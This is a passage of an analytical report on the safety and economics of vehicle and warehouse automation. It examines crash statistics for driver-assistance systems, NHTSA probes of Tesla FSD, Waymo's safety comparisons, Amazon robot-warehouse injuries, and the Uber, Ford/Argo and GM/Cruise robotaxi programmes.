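| Cars and type of crash | On highways | On roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
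|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | no significant difference |

The first column shows about a quarter fewer of these crashes for cars with Nissan's system, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains at least part of the difference. The difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers would rarely use the system and much of it usually doesn't work. Better headlights may be part of the explanation, because the difference in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. More careful drivers may also have chosen to pay for the system.

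HLDI's earlier studies of insurance claims for the same models found no extra benefit from the supervised systems either. The president of IIHS (2024) compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, roughly halved the rate at which Nissans hit the car in front on highways, and drivers don't have to supervise it. A firm can therefore sell a safer car without partial automation.

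However, failing to find a benefit doesn't show that the systems are harmful. Cicchino knew which cars had a supervised system but not when drivers switched it on. In a study of Volvos that Cicchino cites, drivers used a similar system for 8–20% of their highway miles on average. Suppose BMW drivers used theirs for 15%. If the system halved lane-departure crashes while it was on, the overall rate would be 0.925 times as high, and if it doubled them, 1.15 times as high. Both figures fall within the interval for BMW, so at that level of use the results are consistent with either a very good system or a very bad one. Cicchino also warns that these were early designs.

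### Federal investigations of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets, so the results for older BMWs and Nissans don't establish how safe it is.

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's FSD software in glare, fog and airborne dust. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software didn't detect that its cameras were impaired, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla has since updated the warning system, but its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

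NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. That step usually comes before a recall, and the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency was still collecting evidence in July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter raises the possibility that drivers didn't know the software could no longer cope, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The test-track drivers who watched an obstacle and still hit it had a similar problem.

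In October 2025, NHTSA began a second investigation, into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. It covered about 2.9 million cars and started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. That count may have been far from complete, because Tesla told NHTSA in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for possible violations.

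NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Tesla's older Autopilot system in June 2022. The investigation covered more than a dozen crashes with emergency vehicles, Hawkins reported in *The federal government's Tesla Autopilot investigation is moving into a new phase*.

These investigations can show that a system has a dangerous weakness, which is often reason enough to fix it, but they can't determine whether people crash more with the system than without it, because NHTSA opens them in response to crashes and doesn't count the crashes the system prevented.

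### Crashes without miles

Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and complained that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn.

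A system can be on during a crash without causing it. A Tesla crashed into a house in Texas in 2026 and killed a woman inside, but federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). A crash can also be partly the system's fault even if the system was off at impact, so for its visibility investigation NHTSA asks about any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the previous 15 seconds.

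The larger problem is that crash counts don't account for miles driven. If Tesla owners drove twice as many miles with FSD this year as last year, we would expect about twice as many crashes even if the system was equally safe. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual driving. Without mileage for each mode on the same roads, nobody outside the company can compare the modes properly.

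Knowing the total miles driven in each mode isn't enough to compare their safety, because drivers use the modes on different roads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars have 0.5 serious crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on other roads, whether or not the system is on. If 60% of supervised miles and 20% of manual miles are on highways, the supervised rate is 1.1 and the manual rate is 1.7. The supervised rate is about 35% lower even though the system prevents no crashes.

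The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) separates highways from other roads in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. From January to September 2026, Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag deployed numbered 536 on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186%. Other roads made up 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October report, up from 36% in November 2025. A large increase in the number of people using the system could explain the rise on highways, but a shift towards city driving can't.

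Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven, which would be worrying if both figures cover the same systems. Even then, it wouldn't show that FSD is less safe than a human driver without a human crash rate for the same roads and the same kind of crash. Tesla's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers needs the same evidence.

Regulators could have collected much of this data years ago. A researcher urged NHTSA in 2017 to keep a database of cars with partial automation, which others could match with crash reports and insurance claims, according to IIHS's *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*. Researchers could then at least have compared cars with and without a system, though they would still have needed to know when the system was on.

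### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have a much better documented record, mainly because Waymo publishes its mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
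|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals in the table come from a simple calculation that uses the crash totals implied by Waymo's figures and assumes the human rates are exact. The interval for serious crashes is wider because Waymo had only about three of them, compared with the about 58 that human drivers would have had.

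Those intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The human crash rate is the hardest part to get right, because Waymo must report even a scrape to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report their crashes. Waymo therefore assumes that the police don't hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes, and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes.

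The choice of roads matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, so comparing a robotaxi in one city with drivers in the other would be meaningless. Waymo weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day. If robotaxis do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

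Crashes that open airbags fell by about the same proportion as injury crashes, which suggests that Waymo's lower injury rate isn't mainly due to empty robotaxis having nobody inside to hurt. Airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The age of the cars also explains little of the difference. Waymo compares its new cars with an average that includes old ones, but an insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles, which Waymo cites, found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models.

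The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It includes little or no driving in snow, and Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). These limits don't undermine the result for the streets where Waymo operates, but a firm can't assume that its own software would do as well, or that Waymo's would do as well everywhere.

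Waymo chose the methods and supplied the mileage behind its safety figures, though academic journals have published the methods and outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports. An independent IIHS study found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, with Austin as an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). But Waymo's own figures for Austin show an 84% reduction in injury crashes.

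Another study, described by Archer (2026) in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, found the largest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix, whereas Waymo's figures show a smaller reduction in serious crashes there than in any of its other four cities. Differences in which crashes were counted and which human drivers were used for comparison could explain such conflicts. The overall safety advantage of robotaxis is much better established than the ranking of cities.

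### Tesla's driverless taxis

Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's cars are safe. Tesla said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" included every injury, that distance is too short to show much. At the injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, an average driver would have about a 29% chance of going that far without an injury crash, while a car as safe as Waymo's cars there would have about an 82% chance.

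The Cybercab was involved in eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of them happened in driverless taxi service at about 8 km/h or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard. We can't calculate a crash rate for either the taxi service or the tests without knowing the miles driven in each.

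Federal officials are also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The lack of crashes is only limited reassurance, because speeding past a school is dangerous even when nobody is hit.

### Supervised cars and driverless cars

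Nobody has published a good comparison of supervised and driverless cars on the same roads. Motorhead's count of 414 airbag crashes away from highways can't be converted to a crash rate because the mileage is missing. To match Waymo's rate of 0.29 per million miles, Tesla owners would have to have driven about 1.4 billion such miles with driver assistance in those nine months. Their rate would be twice Waymo's if they drove 700 million miles and half of it if they drove 2.8 billion. Even with the mileage, the rates might not be comparable, because suburban streets may be much easier to drive than central San Francisco.

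A supervised car's safety record also reflects its driver's corrections. If the software makes 100 dangerous mistakes and drivers correct 99, the record contains one crash. Without drivers, there could be up to 100 crashes, so a good supervised record is weak evidence that the software is ready to drive alone. It may still be good evidence that the software and the driver together are safe enough to sell.

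For a private buyer, the realistic alternative to a supervised car is usually a modern car with automatic emergency braking. The insurance studies don't show that the supervised car is safer or more dangerous than that. In San Francisco, a passenger can take a Waymo instead of a taxi with supervised software, which would have to be far safer than an ordinary car to match the Waymo. The fourth premise, that the weaker system is less safe than the realistic alternatives, may therefore be true for the taxi and unproven for the private car, even if both use the same software.

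### Robots and injuries in warehouses

Amazon's robotic warehouses are partly automated. Wheeled robots carry racks of goods to workers, who still take items off the racks or put them on. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compared injuries at these warehouses and at Amazon's traditional ones. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones.

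Severe warehouse injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, cause people to miss work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*. Less severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and problems from repeated movements, often put people on lighter duties instead.

Robots can cause both changes because they take over heavy lifting and long walks. A worker who no longer walks between shelves is less likely to fall, but can handle many more items an hour and repeats the same few movements. Ravindran and colleagues found that the faster pace explained at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries. The increase was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale.

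They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick items two to three times as fast as those at traditional sites. Some felt burned out, and others said they would "zone out".

Simpler comparisons seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Anway, on the blog OnLabor, cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions. The report found a rate of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% higher than at its other sites. At a warehouse in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived.

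The conflict is partly over which injuries count as "serious". The union coalition counts an injury as serious if it keeps someone from doing their normal job, even if they still come in and do lighter work. Many of the injuries that Ravindran and colleagues call non-severe would therefore count as serious in the coalition's report.

Suppose 100 workers at a traditional site have one severe injury and four non-severe ones in a year. If robots reduce severe injuries by 40% and increase non-severe ones by 77%, 100 workers at a robotic site would have 0.6 severe injuries and about 7.1 non-severe ones. The total would rise by 54%, from 5 to 7.7, even though severe injuries fell. If the traditional site instead had equal numbers of each, the total would rise by only about 18%, and most of the gap in the union report would need another explanation.

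Differences between the sites could explain the gap in injury rates. Amazon may have put robots in its busiest warehouses, where injury rates might have been higher anyway. Ravindran and colleagues compared changes in injuries instead of only their levels, which removes differences between sites that stay the same over time. Their study is therefore better evidence of how robots affect injuries than the raw gap is. The Tracy figures follow one site over time, but they can't separate the effect of the robots from the effects of anything else that changed there in those four years.

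Amazon also chose how to use the time the robots saved. Anway describes a worker, Candace Dixon, who had to scan and shelve an item every 11 seconds and badly injured her back within two months. A warehouse with the same robots and lower quotas might keep most of the reduction in falls and avoid some of the strains, though its output would be lower.

In the example with one severe injury and four non-severe ones, robots add nearly eight non-severe injuries for every severe one they prevent. A company that counts only injuries that cause missed work will record 40% fewer injuries and overlook the workers moved to lighter duties because of sore backs and shoulders.

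## Case reports: robotaxi programmes at Uber, Ford and General Motors

Uber, Ford and General Motors all gave up robotaxi programmes after years of spending. Crash and injury rates don't show why a company took a risk, but we can check the order of events in each programme. If managers weaken safety to avoid admitting a loss, doubts about the programme should come first, then weaker safety, with the write-off delayed as long as possible.

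### What investigators found at Uber

Uber set up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), in 2015. By March 2018 ATG had more than 1,000 employees. ATG fitted its driving system to Volvo XC90s rather than building its own vehicle. A person could still drive these cars, so they kept much of their value without autonomy.

But selling the cars would have recovered little of what Uber spent. ATG, its self-driving unit, kept 40 of them in Tempe, Arizona. At $50,000 each, they would have brought in $2 million. That is little more than one day's spending at $600 million a year, the lower of two estimates of ATG's budget that Business Insider reported in 2018. Uber's main fallback was its existing ride service with human drivers. That service was losing money, and many observers thought Uber's future depended on no longer having to pay drivers, according to *At Uber, Troubling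 Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of the Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. ATG also hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although ATG's operators often encountered people who did.

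With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. ATG had designed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency that needed hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, it would brake as hard as ATG allowed only if this could still prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe.

The operator was alone in the car, streaming a television show on a phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed ATG's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed too.

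ATG's earlier decisions had left the operator as almost the only protection against a software mistake. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because Volvo's radar and ATG's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that a standard XC90 might have avoided the crash or made it less severe. By the time testing resumed nine months after the crash, ATG had changed the frequency of its radars so that both systems could run together. The interference was therefore probably fixable all along.

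In September and October 2017, ATG had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. ATG told the NTSB that a new tablet made this easy enough for one person, and that one-person crews let it run more test vehicles. The NTSB found that ATG had removed a safeguard and given the remaining operator more work, some of which required looking away from the road. The operator in this crash was distracted by a television show, not the tablet, and a second crew member might well have objected to the show.

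Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In those they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rules on phone use, and ATG fired nine of them. ATG had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

A camera with live alerts would have detected within seconds that Uber's operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, but ATG installed such a system only after the crash. The system would not have flagged the test-track drivers in Victor's experiment, who crashed while watching the road. The Tempe failure was therefore much easier to prevent, and a firm that supervises its own employees has less excuse for it than a carmaker that sells to the public.

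### What Uber's employees alleged

The NTSB attributed ATG's failures to an inadequate safety culture. Employees offered a more specific explanation, which investigators neither confirmed nor rejected.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former ATG employees and saw internal documents. The employees alleged that ATG's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017, would cancel the project and end their highly paid jobs. The leaders therefore wanted to impress him with a smooth ride, planned for about April 2018. Khosrowshahi had indeed considered closing the unit before deciding it was important to Uber's future, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018).

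In November 2017, a product manager at Uber's ATG circulated a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They cited safety, saying that sudden moves could startle other drivers, and they expected the operator to deal with real dangers. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions might also make the ride smoother.

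The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the first email caused the second. The software often reacted to things that weren't there, so engineers had a reason to limit hard braking even if nobody had planned a demonstration. Some employees also told Business Insider that the mistakes were less deliberate and came from teams that didn't know what other teams had switched off.

According to New York Times reporting relayed by Morris, Uber made the cut to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns, and it planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned top managers by email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February, according to Fortune (2018).

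Khosrowshahi later told a staff meeting that "we have screwed up" (Business Insider, *'We have screwed up'*). He was admitting that Uber shared the blame for the death, but not that anyone had compromised safety to make a demonstration smoother.

Even if the allegations are true, fear of a write-off explains little of what happened. Most of ATG's spending was probably on research and staff, so closing it would have left little to write off. Its leaders allegedly feared for their jobs and reputations, and they would have done so even if the accounts had shown no loss.

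Competition explains the cut in operators better than saving money does. ATG could have saved money by employing fewer people for the same number of cars, but it said it wanted more cars on the road. It was far behind Google. According to figures quoted by Boing Boing, ATG's cars needed human help every 13 miles on average, compared with every 5,600 miles for Google's. ATG also used miles driven without human help as a measure of progress. Uber later acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", because operators might hesitate to take control when they should.

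ATG was testing an unfinished system with an operator aboard, not selling a weaker one, and had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017. The case is still relevant to the argument about weaker systems because it shows how badly a company can supervise a machine when safety depends on that supervision.

### What Uber got for its programme

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and monitored the operator live. A year later, it was still limiting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. Testing was much safer by then, but the programme's future was more doubtful than ever. Executives were divided, and one group urged Khosrowshahi to find partners or even sell the unit, according to New York Times reporting carried by ABC15.

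Uber may still have felt some of the old pressure. Business Insider reported, from internal documents, that ATG's senior leaders heard in September 2018 that the unit had to give a prominent public demonstration by 2019. But wanting a public demonstration doesn't necessarily mean taking shortcuts to get it, and Uber had by then lost its permission to test in Arizona.

In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its autonomous vehicle unit, ATG, to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. SiliconANGLE's *Uber sells its autonomous vehicle unit to Amazon-backed Aurora in $4B deal* (2020) puts the price at 45% less than ATG's $7.25 billion valuation the year before, according to Fortune (2020). The price was still more than the $2.5 billion that Uber had spent without getting a reliable car, according to The Information's *Infighting, ‘Busywork,’ Missed Warnings*.

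The salvage value of the technology and the engineers was probably well below $4 billion, although that figure looks excellent compared with the 3.4 cents per dollar of past research that Payne-Mann and Sloan found in bankrupt firms. Uber received a stake in Aurora rather than cash, and it agreed to invest another $400 million in Aurora (Uber, 2020). The deal also guaranteed that Aurora's vehicles would launch on Uber's network, so part of the price may have been for access to Uber's passengers.

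Uber could sell its self-driving unit, ATG, only because other companies still believed in autonomy. ATG had failed to build a reliable self-driving car, but its hundreds of engineers were useful to a firm that was still trying. Investors such as SoftBank and Benchmark had privately pressed Khosrowshahi for months to reconsider the project. Because the buyer paid in shares, Uber could stop funding the project and still benefit if the buyer succeeded.

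### Ford and Argo AI

Argo AI was developing a Level 4 driving system for Ford and Volkswagen. When Ford first invested, it planned to introduce the technology by 2021, according to Electrek. By October 2022, Doug Field was calling a robotaxi that could cope with dense city streets "harder than putting a man on the moon", as quoted by Fortune.

Ford had much more to write off than Uber because it owned Argo as an investment and still had a large asset on its books that depended on the programme. When it decided to leave the programme, Ford recorded a $2.7 billion pre-tax impairment and reported a net loss of $827 million for the quarter, according to Lienert and White (2022). Without the impairment, it would have reported a profit.

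Ford's managers took the loss on their autonomy programme. If managers often kept such programmes alive to avoid a write-off, Ford's should have been among the most tempted to do so. They may have waited too long, since Ford had missed its target by at least ten months, but that is a short delay for such a difficult project.

Ford could acknowledge the loss without straining its finances. The impairment used no cash, and in the same quarter Ford generated $3.6 billion of free cash flow and had nearly $50 billion available, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Ford's decision is therefore weak evidence of how a start-up or a company close to breaching a loan condition would act.

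Ford moved its spending to Level 3 and "Level 2+" driver assistance. Level 2+ is an industry name for more capable systems that a driver must still watch. According to Autocar, Ford planned to hire engineers from Argo for this work. Turning to a weaker system didn't save Ford from the write-off, because better driver assistance would have added to its profits without making its stake in Argo worth $2.7 billion again. A firm can hide a loss only by finding a use for the asset that lost its value, and Ford mostly needed Argo's engineers.

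Driver assistance was also a reasonable business in its own right, since a private car has no paid driver to replace. A company that shared Ford's doubts about profits from full autonomy could have chosen driver assistance even if it had never invested in Argo.

The reporting on Argo's closure covers money and timing, but not how the company ran its tests. We can therefore learn something from the case about the third premise, that managers would rather sell a weaker system than record a loss, but nothing about whether doubts over a programme make it less safe.

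### General Motors and the Origin

Lienert and White pointed out that General Motors was increasing its investment in Cruise while Ford was leaving. Cruise's main dedicated design, the Origin, had no steering wheel or pedals, so it had little fallback value of its own.

General Motors had re-tooled its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, Factory ZERO, to build the Origin alongside the Hummer, Silverado and Sierra electric trucks, according to a company filing reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. The Origin was a dedicated robotaxi design, but most of the factory could also build other vehicles. Tesla's executives had proposed a similar arrangement for the Cybercab.

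But a fallback can lose value too. All of the plant's other products were electric, and American demand for electric vehicles slowed in 2025. General Motors recorded $7.9 billion in charges on its electric vehicle business that year, partly because it wrote tooling and equipment down to a "nominal salvage value", according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). The filing doesn't give a figure for Factory ZERO. Still, a company that plans to reuse a factory should ask whether the other product might fail for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

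### The San Francisco crash and what Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. It was trying to pull over because its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with serious injuries.

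Pulling over is often the right response to a crash, but here it made the injuries worse. A driver aboard would probably have realised that someone might be under the car. Cruise's remote staff could help its vehicles, but investigators couldn't later establish what they saw that evening. Under the argument about weaker systems, we would expect harm to come from a firm that puts a person back in charge, but this harm came partly from having nobody in the car.

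Cruise then failed to give regulators the full story. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had tried to show officials a video of the dragging in several meetings, but connection problems kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts", as quoted in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The company also kept giving an incomplete account after it knew more.

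The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators at Cruise, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone intended to mislead them. Its finding on intent wasn't final, because the Justice Department was also investigating, according to Fortune (2024), and Cruise later settled with federal authorities.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its parent company, General Motors. This is a more important problem for tracing the source of the pressure on Cruise, because the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but covers none of General Motors' and almost none of the contact between the two companies. If General Motors had been pressing Cruise to grow or to protect General Motors' investment, the report would be unlikely to contain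 evidence of it.

News coverage also warrants some caution. Luu read five articles about the Quinn Emanuel report and concluded that four were probably written by people who hadn't read it. According to Smith, Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA, which complicates the story of a cover-up.

### Why the order of events at Cruise matters

Cruise was expanding when its crash happened, 14 months before General Motors gave up on robotaxis. Managers who expected the business to succeed had little reason to worry about a write-off, so the case does not easily fit the simple argument about weaker systems, which starts with doubts about autonomy.

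Cruise had a reason to keep its permits. Quinn Emanuel described a "myopic focus" on protecting the company's reputation. A company that needs permission to run driverless cars in each new city can lose years of growth if officials stop trusting it. If Cruise had expected $5 billion in future profits from expansion, the temptation to play down a bad crash would have been the same whether it had already spent $1 billion or $10 billion.

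A dedicated design can still strengthen this temptation. If regulators withdraw permission for driverless rides, a company can put drivers in ordinary cars but has to park its Origins. But the Origin probably had little to do with this crash, because it never became the main vehicle in Cruise's service.

Cruise's concealment failed, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew its permits before the end of October. Cruise then paused all its driverless, supervised and manual operations in the country. It could have argued that cars with safety drivers were a safe substitute while it repaired its reputation, but it stopped those too rather than rush out a weaker system.

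### What General Motors wrote off

General Motors' filing gives three rounds of charges at Cruise. The figures include the share that fell on Cruise's outside investors.

| Date | Event | Charge | Non-cash part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cruise pauses its operations | $529 million | $250 million |
| June 2024 | Cruise delays the Origin indefinitely | $631 million | most of it |
| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding robotaxis | $522 million | $173 million |

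General Motors' charges total about $1.7 billion. It recorded the largest one six months before it decided to leave the robotaxi business, although it could have tried to keep the Origin on its books as an unfinished product awaiting permission. Fear of a write-off is therefore an unlikely reason for its continued funding of Cruise in those months.

In October 2023, General Motors knew about one terrible crash and a breakdown in trust with regulators, but it didn't yet know whether Cruise could recover. It continued for another year, betting that Cruise could. Critics could argue that it should have closed Cruise in October 2023 instead of spreading the bad news over three announcements. As with the hypothetical firm that pays for one more try, we would need to know what chance of success General Motors saw before we could call this escalation.

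When General Motors closed its robotaxi business in December 2024, it cited competition and the "considerable time and expense" of expanding, in a statement reproduced by S&P Global. Future costs and rivals are the right things to consider when deciding whether to continue. Managers also have an interest in giving these reasons for a closure, because admitting that they couldn't make the business work would sound much worse.

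Closing had its own costs. General Motors had paid $633 million in cash by the end of 2025 to restructure Cruise. Unlike a write-off, these are payments that a company can avoid or postpone by keeping the programme going. A manager who hesitates to close a programme may therefore be worried about these payments as well as an embarrassing write-off.

### From Cruise to Super Cruise

In February 2025, General Motors bought out Cruise's remaining outside investors, began winding down the robotaxi operations and combined Cruise's technical work with its own. According to a January 2026 filing, the merged team is developing driver assistance for privately owned cars and hopes to reach full autonomy later. Its main product is Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on more than 600,000 miles of roads in the United States and Canada, as long as they pay attention.

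General Motors was already selling Super Cruise before it closed Cruise, so the product is not a renamed version of the failed robotaxi. The company had a business reason to improve Super Cruise whatever happened to the robotaxi, and it hoped to use Cruise's software, engineers and lessons from more than 5 million driverless miles. Reusing them raised the fallback value of the robotaxi programme and could make Super Cruise safer.

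If robotaxi technology makes Super Cruise more reliable, drivers may watch it less carefully, as Bainbridge's argument implies. General Motors would need to improve its driver monitoring along with its software.

A city resident who wanted a driverless taxi cannot use Super Cruise as a substitute. A car buyer would otherwise have had an earlier version of Super Cruise or a car without it. General Motors did not give either customer a less safe product to protect the money it had spent on the Origin.

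### Waymo's bet

Waymo stayed in the robotaxi business, which Uber, Ford and General Motors left. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo buys vehicles from carmakers and adds its own computers and sensors, most recently to vans from the Chinese company Zeekr. This let it work on autonomous driving without developing a new vehicle. If its software had failed, it could have removed the equipment and sold at least some of the vehicles.

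The choice of vehicle can't explain why Waymo succeeded, though, because Uber also modified ordinary cars and failed. In 2018, Google's cars, which became Waymo's, could go 5,600 miles without human help, compared with 13 for Uber's. These figures may not be comparable, because companies test on different roads and count interventions differently, but a 430-fold gap probably means that Google's software was much better.

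In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). In September, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

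Ford and General Motors were wrong if they thought nobody could build a robotaxi service soon, but they may have been right that they couldn't make money from one. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. If a car costs $1 a mile to run and half of its miles are empty, each mile with a passenger has to bring in $2 to cover costs. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026, which suggests that lenders are confident but doesn't show whether the rides are profitable.

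General Motors would have found it hard to catch up, because a fleet restarted in 2025 would now be competing with thousands of driverless cars from a rival with years more experience and a strong safety record. The company could have spent several billion dollars more and still come second, in which case closing the programme was a good decision even though the technology worked.

Waymo reportedly wants to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as it had in October 2026. The histories of Uber and Cruise give reason to worry about this plan, even though Waymo's investors have no failed product to write off and the simple argument about weaker systems therefore doesn't apply. Uber removed the second operator from each car to put more cars on the road, and Cruise misled regulators while it was trying to grow. Waymo will have to hire remote staff, enter unfamiliar cities and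 keep the trust of many more officials in 14 months, and its good record so far comes from a much smaller fleet.

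## Case reports: cars built or sold for autonomy still to come

Tesla designed the Cybercab around software that didn't work yet, whereas Waymo fits its equipment to other companies' vehicles. Tesla has since started taking orders from private buyers too, so customers may bear part of the loss if the autonomy falls short.

### The Cybercab's first months

Musk acknowledged the risk of leaving the steering wheel out of the Cybercab. "We're going to take that risk," he said during the design work, as quoted by Electrek. The risk still looked large in October 2025, when Denholm said that Tesla could add controls if it had to. Tesla's robotaxis then carried safety monitors, and Electrek argued that the company would need a steering wheel to sell the Cybercab in significant volume. Less than a year later, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with Cybercabs that had no wheel or pedals.

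Musk's gamble was better than it looked in 2022, partly because cars take years to develop. Tesla planned to start production in 2026, so its software had about four years to improve before the missing steering wheel could cost the company money. The gamble therefore depended on the chance of having working software by 2026. A firm that can put its product on sale in six months has much less time to improve its software.

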